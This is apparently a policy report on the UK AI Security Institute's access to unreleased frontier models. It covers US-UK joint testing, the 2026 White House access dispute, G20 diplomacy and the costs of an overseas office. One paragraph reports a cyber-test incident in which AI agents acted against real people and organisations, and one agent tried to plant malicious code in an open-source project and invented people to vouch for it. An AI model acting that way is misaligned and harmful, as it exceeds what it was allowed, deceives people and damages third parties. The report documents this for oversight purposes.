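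Several countries could pool their staff in a regional institute, which could afford better computers and a wider range of experts than any of them could alone. Britain has supported something similar in sub-Saharan Africa, a hub that the UK government says will train researchers and policymakers, build technical tools for African conditions and give Africans more say in global rules. The hub is closer to a research centre than to a shared government testing team, whose members would have to settle harder questions, such as which model to test first and who could see a secret result.

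Relying on an ally to test models is the cheapest option. The OECD's entry on AISI mentions a British platform on which invited international partners can run standard evaluations, although the entry misdates AISI's renaming and may be unreliable on other details. On 30 November 2026 Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But an ally may test what matters to its own ministers, may not be free to share the results, and can lose its access to models without warning.

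The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then to start with light tests to see if deeper ones are worthwhile. For most small countries, this suggests having one specialism and a handful of generalists who can read an ally's report critically. To avoid simply taking the ally's word for it, those generalists should be able to ask how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and what the testers ran out of time to do.

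### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham announced the G20 plan in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. In his speech to the UN General Assembly, he called Britain America's closest ally and mentioned its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Burnham*). Norway and Finland had launched a competing initiative for international control of AI the day before, and more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

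By the end of November the proposed agreement was called the Manchester Compact. It would be based on Burnham's four principles, which include independent checks on developers. The Straits Times reported that Burnham wants an agreement during Britain's presidency but accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI's proposed standards are due before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. AISI therefore has a few weeks at most to do work that has been slow even within its own network of ten fairly friendly members.

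Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, compares the plan with Gordon Brown's work as the last British leader to chair the G20, when he brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The comparison makes Burnham's chances look better than they are, because every G20 member had already suffered from the crisis by 2009, whereas governments still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

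On 2 September all G20 members, including Britain and China, endorsed the American-led Carolina Principles. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), these non-binding principles discourage new regulatory bodies for AI and encourage governments to consider what is lost by delaying useful products. Donald Trump was due to present them to G20 leaders for adoption in Florida, weeks after Burnham called for urgent guardrails.

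The two plans don't strictly contradict each other. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) calls on members to preserve national sovereignty in governing technology, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". AISI is not a regulator, so a country could create a similar institute to carry out Burnham's independent checks and still keep to the principles. A new body to license frontier models would be much harder to reconcile with them.

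Two analyses from Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, suggest different routes. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026), published in October, observes that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. In December, Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China.

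Krasodomski is right that the main difficulty is getting the United States and China into the same agreement. American companies make the most capable models and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, so an agreement without both countries would mostly cover governments that buy AI. Relations between the two are poor. The Star reported that Chinese state media had accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. According to Maxwell, the United States and nine allies signed a declaration in November on securing the AI supply chain against China.

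A coalition of middle powers would still have some influence. Its members could refuse to buy a model for hospitals or tax offices unless independent experts had tested it, and could accept each other's results so that companies did not have to repeat the tests in every country. They could start in 2027 and remain open to the United States and China joining. But the coalition would do little about what companies build inside their own laboratories, where AISI's directors think the greatest danger lies.

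Enikos reports disagreements within the British government. Burnham is also asking other countries to accept independent checks on developers when his own testers have no legal right to see a model. Foreign governments may reasonably ask why Parliament hasn't first passed a law giving the testers that right.

The wording of the compact will show how much Britain has achieved. To improve on the vague agreement on testing made at Bletchley Park, it would need to state who does the checks, how soon a developer must report a serious incident and which governments receive the report. If the leaders sign only the four principles, any of them could claim to be complying already.

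## Relying on the United States: joint testing and the 2026 access dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so AISI can test their unreleased models only if the US government tolerates it. For most of AISI's first three years this was no obstacle, because the two governments tested models together. In September 2026 the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request in October, but AISI's access was interrupted for longer than the 17 days usually cited.

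### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, like AISI's. President Biden had also ordered developers to send the government the results of their own safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*.

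The institute also set up a taskforce on national security risks, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that the group has kept growing under the new administration.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). SSTI reported that CAISI would write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same".

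Two of CAISI's tasks concerned other countries. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. British ministers had been promising to give AISI a basis in law, which might make it the kind of body that CAISI, its closest partner, had been told to resist.

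### What the two institutes did together

The British and American technology ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. AISI summarised it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and transfer staff. The promise to share access was the most ambitious part, because companies owned the models and could each decide what to show to whom.

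The UK and US institutes first tested an unreleased model together in autumn 2024, when each ran its own tasks on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their joint report compared the model with the best of several earlier ones.

| Subject | US institute | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges; the best earlier model solved 35% | Solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks in a set of 47 challenges, most of them private; the best earlier model solved 29% |
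| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to other AI models; the best earlier model achieved 48% | Completed 66% of software tasks; the best earlier model completed 64% |
| Safeguards | Publicly known attacks worked in most cases | Public and private attacks worked routinely |

Claude did slightly worse at hacking than its best rival in the American tests, but better in AISI's. The American gap was only one challenge out of 40, with 13 successes (32.5%) against 14 (35%). Neither government would have learned much about hacking from its own figures alone. On safeguards, the two teams reached the same conclusion using different methods, which makes it more convincing.

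OpenAI's o1 followed in December and solved 18 of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had managed. This was a clearer lead, although it still came from a small set of challenges.

The partnership continued after a change of US president and the renaming of both institutes. In September 2025 NIST said that CAISI had worked with AISI on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, when AISI had much more funding than CAISI.

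### How the White House took charge of reviews

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Within weeks the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, was meeting technology companies to discuss the model's hacking abilities. Axios reported that it was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

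CAISI was still gaining work in May, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements allowed tests in classified settings. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noticed that the details later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

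#### The executive order of 2 June

Trump then signed an order that gave most of the authority to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models for review.

| Body | Role under the order |
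|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Its director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" |
| Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on both |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the design; CAISI is not named |

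A developer in the scheme would give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The government and the developer would choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't mention allied governments, so AISI had no guaranteed place among them. Even a trusted partner would have to wait for the American review. The order also rules out compulsory licensing or clearance of models.

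#### Three interventions in one summer

Later in June the administration used a stronger power than a voluntary framework. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards, so it issued an export control directive, and Anthropic took both models down, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*.

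Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how access returned. The head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to settle. CAISI seems to have supplied the expertise while more senior people made the decision. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in July. According to eWeek, it limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let AISI test it.

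British analysts took the directive as a warning. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, called it a direct expression of the control the United States can exert over any AI company. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) described a white paper which argued that hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on an American model could lose access to it on the US government's orders.

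Next, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first such request before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but the company agreed. It launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

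In July CNBC reported that both companies would now need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both accounts can be true, because a company that had watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market would think carefully before refusing a voluntary request.

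The third intervention was the framework itself. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government would show the framework only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that officials had accepted the companies' request to keep running comparison tests during development without interference, and were still deciding what NIST and CISA would do.

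#### What is left to CAISI

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of models while it put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about it (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The halt was partial. NIST has since listed CAISI assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI also writes guidance on evaluation and incident response, and advises the agency that buys technology for the US government. It has apparently changed its name again, since it appears in NIST's latest notices as CAISSI, alongside references to "super intelligence".

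CAISI still tests models and writes standards, but the NSA decides which models need review, and the White House deals with the companies about releasing them. This change matters to AISI because its agreements and personal contacts were mostly with CAISI. A British official who wanted early access to a model in September 2026 needed an ally in the National Cyber Director's office.

### The dispute, step by step

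- **1 September 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a limited group. AISI has not received Mythos 5.1 for testing.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before launch.
- **9 September:** several news sites relay a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that this is the first time an Anthropic release has gone ahead without AISI's tests.
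- **22 September:** Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham meet at the United Nations on the same day.
- **24 September:** Politico reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director has asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US has reviewed them.
- **25 September:** a British official confirms this to Bloomberg.
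- **11 October:** The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision.
- **12 October:** Narayan says that AISI will keep its access to models before release.

### How long the interruption lasted

The 17 days are the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, which is how long the public had known about the request. AISI's access had already failed by then.

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? |
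|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes |

For Anthropic, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal. It must have been longer, because AISI would normally have started work before the launch.

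The interruption was shorter for OpenAI. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra just before 3 September, so the gap was at most about 38 days. If it began with the models of 22 September, it was 19 days or slightly more. The evidence for those models is weaker than for Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked them to the White House request based on Politico's report, and neither company confirmed it.

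Google DeepMind's position is the least clear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites The Telegraph as saying that AISI regained access to Google DeepMind's models as well. But Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the reports identifies a Google model that AISI could not access.

AISI still had some access to Anthropic's newest technology. Fable 5.1, which anyone could use from 1 September, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 (AWS, 2026). AISI could test Fable 5.1, but that version blocks much of the cyber and biology work that AISI most wants to examine.

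### What each side said and did

A senior American official told Politico that the government made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. The official said it also wanted the first review "because they're American companies", and claimed that this had been policy for every new frontier model, Stan reported.

The first reason is sensible, because the government needs time to fix its own computers if a new model can break into widely used software. But this justifies only a short delay, and AISI had been testing such models for two years. The second reason is about who should be in charge. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian article on the reversal, reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

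Anthropic did not publicly explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1. In its launch announcement, the company said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. That month it gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 to test, but not Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

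Some later reports, including Butcher's, say the White House request prompted Anthropic's decision. The published dates don't settle this, because Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. The White House may have asked privately in August, or Anthropic may have guessed what the White House wanted after the events of June. The official's remark about a standing policy and Anthropic's announcement suggest American influence.

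An incident during AISI's cyber tests in July may also explain why Anthropic withheld the model. Agents based on Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. eWeek reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. A company could reasonably hesitate to give the next version to the same testers a few weeks later. But the incident doesn't explain why the White House request also covered OpenAI, or why Anthropic kept the model from all foreign organisations.

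OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra and declined to comment on the later request. According to Kommersant, Politico reported that the companies did not object to the request. Neither company had much reason to oppose its own government over a British test that no law required.

The British government avoided publicly criticising either the companies or Washington. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. Privately, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, and Narayan lobbied for AISI's access. This quiet approach seems to have worked, or at least did no harm, but MPs and the public had to learn about the problem from newspapers.

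### Two readings of the reversal

#### Voluntary access fails when the host government objects

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the episode was "just the start of what is to come", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

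The events of September support much of this. The White House's request had no legal force, yet the companies apparently complied. AISI had spent almost three years earning their trust, but that did not protect its access. The British testing law that Newton-Rex proposes would have been of little use against such a request.

McBride's forecast looks too bleak so far. AISI regained access within weeks, and it tested a leading OpenAI model the week that Anthropic launched without it. A government determined to keep its models from foreigners would not have given way so soon. But his forecast covers the next two years, and the American policy that caused the dispute is still in place.

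#### AISI is too useful for Washington to exclude

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If AISI finds a weakness in an American model, the developer can fix it for American users too. On this reading, the White House soon realised it was turning away free help from a close ally.

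The difficulty is that no American official has publicly given this as the reason. When The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, the White House had not responded to Reuters' request for comment. There are at least three other explanations:

- Narayan's lobbying may have succeeded for diplomatic reasons, whatever the White House thought of AISI's tests.
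- The administration was becoming more concerned about AI safety in general. Two days before the reported reversal, Trump's new AI taskforce said that developers must report security incidents.
- American reviewers may simply have finished with the models in question. The White House had asked the companies to wait for its review, and had not asked them to exclude AISI for good.

AISI's expertise probably helped Narayan's case because it gave him something to offer in return for access. But AISI was just as expert in early September, when it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. Its expertise gives Britain a good argument for access, but someone in Washington still has to accept that argument each time.

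The evidence therefore better supports the first reading, though access did fail temporarily for some models. Even a temporary failure can matter, because AISI lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If that model had been much more dangerous than the one before, British ministers would have learned about it from Anthropic or the Americans.

### Access since October

Anthropic and AISI were cooperating publicly again within two weeks. On 23 October they published separate reports on the July incident, and Anthropic confirmed that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This removed one possible reason for the company to withhold a model.

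AISI then tested the two most important American releases of November, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, before they launched. Its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the company had made an exception or changed its policy. The evidence was mixed, because AISI reportedly did not receive Opus 5.5 three weeks later but did receive Mythos 5.2.

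Two tests are encouraging, but they don't show whether AISI has the access it had before the summer. If American officials still test models first, AISI may get a model only when the developer has little time left to change it. Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra is within the range that companies allowed before the dispute, so it isn't evidence of a new restriction or an improvement.

The government doesn't publish a list of the models AISI tests, so outsiders can't easily track which ones it receives. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Hansard. Publishing a list a month after each launch would protect companies' plans just as well, and MPs would have known about Mythos 5.1 without relying on the Financial Times.

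### How another government could depend less on Washington

A government that wants to test American models can't remove this risk, but it can negotiate before the next dispute. Its most useful step would be a written agreement with the White House that names its institute as a trusted partner under the June order and sets how long the American review may take before the institute gets the model. Testing at the same time, as Britain and the United States did in 2024, would be better still. To address the security concern, the institute could offer to share its findings and accept American rules on handling the model.

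The institute also needs contacts beyond CAISI. Britain has an advantage because GCHQ has worked closely with the NSA for decades, and the NSA now decides which models the review covers. A country without such a relationship would have to rely on its embassy in Washington. An office near the companies would help less with this problem, because the request came from the White House.

An institute that depends on one country also has reason to test open-weight models from elsewhere, which would keep its testers in practice during a dispute.

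Signs of trouble would appear before a company openly refused access. The institute might start to receive models later than its American counterpart, or get only the public version when it used to get one without safeguards. Companies might start saying they need to check with Washington before agreeing to a routine request. An institute should record these changes and tell ministers at once, because a minister can raise a delay of a few days with the White House before a model's launch but can do little afterwards.

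## Deciding whether to open an office in an AI hub abroad

On 20 May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced that AISI would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. There is no public sign that it opened. AISI built its staff of about 200 in London instead, and still tested many leading American models before their release. A new institute could probably get most of what Britain wanted from San Francisco by sending staff there regularly and placing one official in the consulate.

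### The plan of May 2024

AISI planned to recruit a technical team under a research director, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The team would complement the London headquarters, which had just over 30 technical staff. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that there was no information yet on specific roles or the size of the team.

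The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons for opening the office: to hire more talented people, to work closely with the US AI Safety Institute and to have more contact with other AI researchers. Donelan told TechCrunch, in an interview that appears in techcom.pages.dev's *UK opens office in San Francisco to tackle AI risk*, that staff there would also have access to the headquarters of many AI companies. She acknowledged that several of these companies already had bases in Britain, but thought a British base in California would still be useful and would give AISI another pool of recruits. VCPost's *UK to Put Up Office in San Francisco to Address AI Risks* (2024), which summarises the same TechCrunch report, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the companies AISI wanted to be near.

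Donelan also had diplomatic hopes. In *UK AI Safety Institute to Expand to San Francisco*, Carter quotes her as saying that opening overseas and building on the American alliance were "central to my plan to set new, international standards on AI safety".

San Francisco suited some of these aims much better than others. It is a good place to recruit AI engineers and meet their employers. But the US institute belonged to NIST, which is based in Maryland, and the officials who decide American AI policy work in Washington, a five-hour flight away.

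### What happened to the office

On the day of the announcement, Ian Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's progress report that jobs in San Francisco would open soon. Two days later Rishi Sunak called a general election, which Labour won in July.

Coulter reported for Reuters on 29 August that the new government was considering scrapping the office, according to one source close to DSIT. The office had been due to open over the summer but evidently had not. The source thought that reining in work on existential risks was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives. Money was also short. Labour said it had to fill a £22 billion hole in the public finances, and had already cancelled £1.3 billion of technology investment, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Scrapping a small office would have saved very little by comparison.

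One anonymous source is weak evidence that ministers dropped the plan, but what AISI published afterwards points the same way:

- In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, reviewed AISI's tests, research and international work without mentioning San Francisco.
- By December 2025 AISI had published nothing more about the office in its list of posts about the organisation.
- In 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* advert required at least three days a week in the London office.
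- In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a director in London, with responsibility for its international strategy.
- In July the AI Security Institute's *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* advert offered London or Manchester, and anyone in Manchester would have to travel to London twice a week.
- In November the AI Security Institute offered recruits a desk in London or in one of six other British towns and cities. The only mention of working overseas was "occasional remote work abroad".

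AISI does not appear to have named a research director for San Francisco or given a headcount or address. Ministers have answered questions about its international work, including one in Hansard in March 2026, but no known answer covers what happened to the plan. The department's accounts are little help, because a short lease and a few salaries would be hard to find in them.

Labour most likely shelved the office in late 2024 without announcing the decision. A few people may have worked from California for a time, but AISI would have needed to advertise to hire a whole technical team. An MP could settle this with one written question asking whether the government ever signed a lease or employed anyone in California for AISI, and how much it spent.

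### What other governments' missions have achieved

Governments have kept technology diplomats near San Francisco since 2017, when Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry. Diplo (2023), a foundation that trains diplomats, says these technology diplomats deal with companies, think tanks, civil society and universities. Their missions show how easily a foreign official can get companies to talk, although the missions don't test AI models.

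#### Denmark's technology ambassador

Casper Klynge, Denmark's first ambassador to Silicon Valley, ran into "a wall of indifference" from tech companies, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018). He thought his mission mattered more after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. But a year into the job, he was still trying to get the companies to talk and listen.

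Contact with the big companies did improve. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, Klynge's successor said relations were mature enough for the staff in California to handle the daily work. The Danish government, which had invented the post, then moved the ambassador to Copenhagen, apparently in 2023, to spend more time on Brussels, Asia and Africa.

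Unusually, Denmark publishes targets for its Tech Ambassador's office. The office's *KPI 6* reports about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses a year, against a target of ten. The office calls them pivotal to Danish digital policy but gives no example of a decision they changed.

*KPI 4*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports that the office arranged for a Danish minister to meet Atom Computing, a quantum computing company that later set up its European offices in Copenhagen. This was a success in attracting investment, but an AI safety institute that courted companies in the same way would increase its risk of capture by industry.

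Denmark still has a team in Palo Alto. Its Tech Ambassador's office recently advertised for someone to work on security policy and emerging technology (*Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark’s Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*).

#### The EU's San Francisco office

The EU opened its San Francisco office in 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, who had spent more than 30 years at the European Commission. Wanat (2023) put the team at five people in *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech*. According to CDE Almería's *EU opens new office in San Francisco to reinforce its digital diplomacy*, the office reports to the EU's delegation in Washington and promotes European standards, technologies and rules.

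Much of its visible work is explaining European law to people who will have to follow it. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists a session on the AI Act in December 2023 and another on the new AI Office in March 2024. De Graaf still headed the San Francisco office in May 2026 (EEAS, *Europe Day 2026 in San Francisco*, 2026). Later that month, the President of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, visited the city to meet technology companies, investors and researchers.

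An office that keeps the same head for nearly four years can build useful relationships, but there is little public evidence that companies changed a product because of the EU's San Francisco office. The EU's right to examine AI models comes from the AI Act and would be just as strong if that office closed.

#### Britain's technology envoy

Britain already had a technology envoy in San Francisco, Joe White, when it planned the AISI office. White was also consul general, and the UK government's *Joe White appointed HM Consul-General, San Francisco* says this was the first time the two roles had been combined. He had spent 20 years in digital technology as an entrepreneur and investor. His government biography, *Joe White MBE*, says he was envoy from 2020 to 2024.

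In LBC's *UK reputation as ‘sensible’ regulator will help it keep leadership role* (2024), White said that Britain's reputation as "sensible" and "reasonable" had helped the government organise the Bletchley summit. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the leading companies did attend, and an envoy they knew may well have helped persuade them.

The current consul general, Eleanor Kiloh, is a career diplomat. According to *British Consul General in San Francisco*, she represents Britain in Northern California and six other states, including Alaska, and her consulate deals with climate, trade and British nationals as well as technology. She is unlikely to have time to follow AI research closely, but an AISI official could join her staff without the government opening a new office.

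### Four ways to be present

A government can send visitors, post an attaché (a specialist who works in an embassy or consulate), employ a small research team or build a full laboratory. The table shows how Britain's usual rules on pay and security would apply to each option. The entries are inferred because AISI never published terms for San Francisco.

| | Regular visits | Attaché | Small research team | Full laboratory |
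|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Civil servants on their usual contracts | Civil servant on a posting of two or three years | Mostly local contracts | Local contracts, perhaps through a separate legal body |
| Pay | Usual salary and travel costs | Usual salary, housing and allowances | Local rates, or close to them | Local rates, with many more support staff |
| Clearance | Staff already have it | Needed before the posting | Out of reach for most local recruits | Needed for a group sent from home |
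| Secret material | Stays at home | Only on the consulate's secure systems | None | Only in secure rooms that the institute builds and guards |
| Conflicts of interest | Home rules, with limits on hospitality | Home rules and a fixed term | Shares, partners' jobs and future employers | The same problems with more people |

Visits are the obvious way to start. Staff can see several companies in a week, and can meet other governments on the same trip if it coincides with an event such as the first meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco. But companies know when visitors are coming and can prepare what they see.

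An attaché can meet people informally, introduce visitors from London and notice when a company becomes less friendly. The job needs someone who understands the tests and can send ministers a clear report. An attaché wouldn't run many tests, and after three years might know the companies' staff better than their own colleagues at home. A fixed term limits this risk, but the next attaché has to build new relationships.

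Security clearance is the hardest problem for a research team. Most people hired in California would fail the residence requirement for British clearance. They could work on general testing software, open-weight models or ways to control AI agents, but not on classified biology or cyber tests. Some unclassified work might also be hard to staff, since the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its red team states a strong preference for people eligible for counter-terrorist clearance.

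Conflict-of-interest rules would also be harder to apply in San Francisco. Many AI researchers there have a partner or flatmate who works at one of the AI companies, or still hold shares in one. A team of seven could not bar many of its researchers from testing the companies they have ties to. The institute might have trouble restricting where staff work after they leave, because California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A foreign government would need local legal advice before assuming its own rules applied.

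A full laboratory would have its own computers, secure rooms and managers. The main reason to build one would be to get regular access to model weights that a company keeps on its premises, but no company has offered AISI that. A government that can afford a laboratory should first make sure staff at its institute's headquarters can study the weights of open models.

### What a team of ten would cost

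This costing compares what a team of one research director, seven experienced researchers and two operations staff would cost in London and in San Francisco. It leaves out computing, which would cost about the same in either place, and uses an exchange rate of £3 to $4.

The London salaries come from job adverts. The director earns £145,000, the top of AISI's usual range, and each researcher earns £110,000, the middle of a senior band. The operations staff earn £60,000, about the middle of the range in *International AI Senior Policy Advisor*, a 2026 DSIT advert for a job covering the Americas and AISI. The employer also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary and National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% on the part of each salary above £5,000.

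The other figures are assumptions. In San Francisco, the director earns $450,000, the researchers $300,000 each and the operations staff $125,000 each, with no equity. Health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes add 25%. A desk, with its share of rent and services, costs £15,000 in London and $24,000 in San Francisco. Each team makes 20 transatlantic trips at £4,000 each. The San Francisco team also needs $300,000 for lawyers, payroll and security.

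| Annual cost | London | San Francisco on London salaries | San Francisco on assumed market salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £1,035,000 | £1,035,000 | £2,100,000 |
| Pensions, benefits and payroll taxes | £329,000 | £259,000 | £525,000 |
| Office | £150,000 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Travel | £80,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Local lawyers, payroll and security | None | £225,000 | £225,000 |
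| **Total** | **£1,594,000** | **£1,779,000** | **£3,110,000** |

If staff were paid London salaries, a team in San Francisco would cost only 12% more than one in London, but it would probably struggle to hire. At market salaries, ten people in San Francisco would cost almost as much as twenty in London. Rent affects the total much less than pay does. Doubling the San Francisco office cost would add £180,000, while paying each researcher another $100,000 would add about £656,000, including benefits.

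AISI could afford either version, since the more expensive one would take less than 5% of its £66 million a year. Fairness between colleagues would be harder, because a researcher in San Francisco would earn about twice as much as one in London for the same work. The local director would earn the equivalent of £337,500, about £100,000 more than the Chief Research Officer.

Coulter reported a 2024 estimate that AISI would pay staff market rates of "upwards of $100,000 each". $100,000 is about £75,000, which is less than AISI now pays many of its researchers in London. If ministers budgeted close to that amount, they were either planning to hire junior staff or had underestimated market salaries.

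Visits and an attaché are both far cheaper than an office. Twenty trips cost £80,000 on the same assumption, and an attaché might cost £250,000 a year with housing and allowances.

### The case for an office

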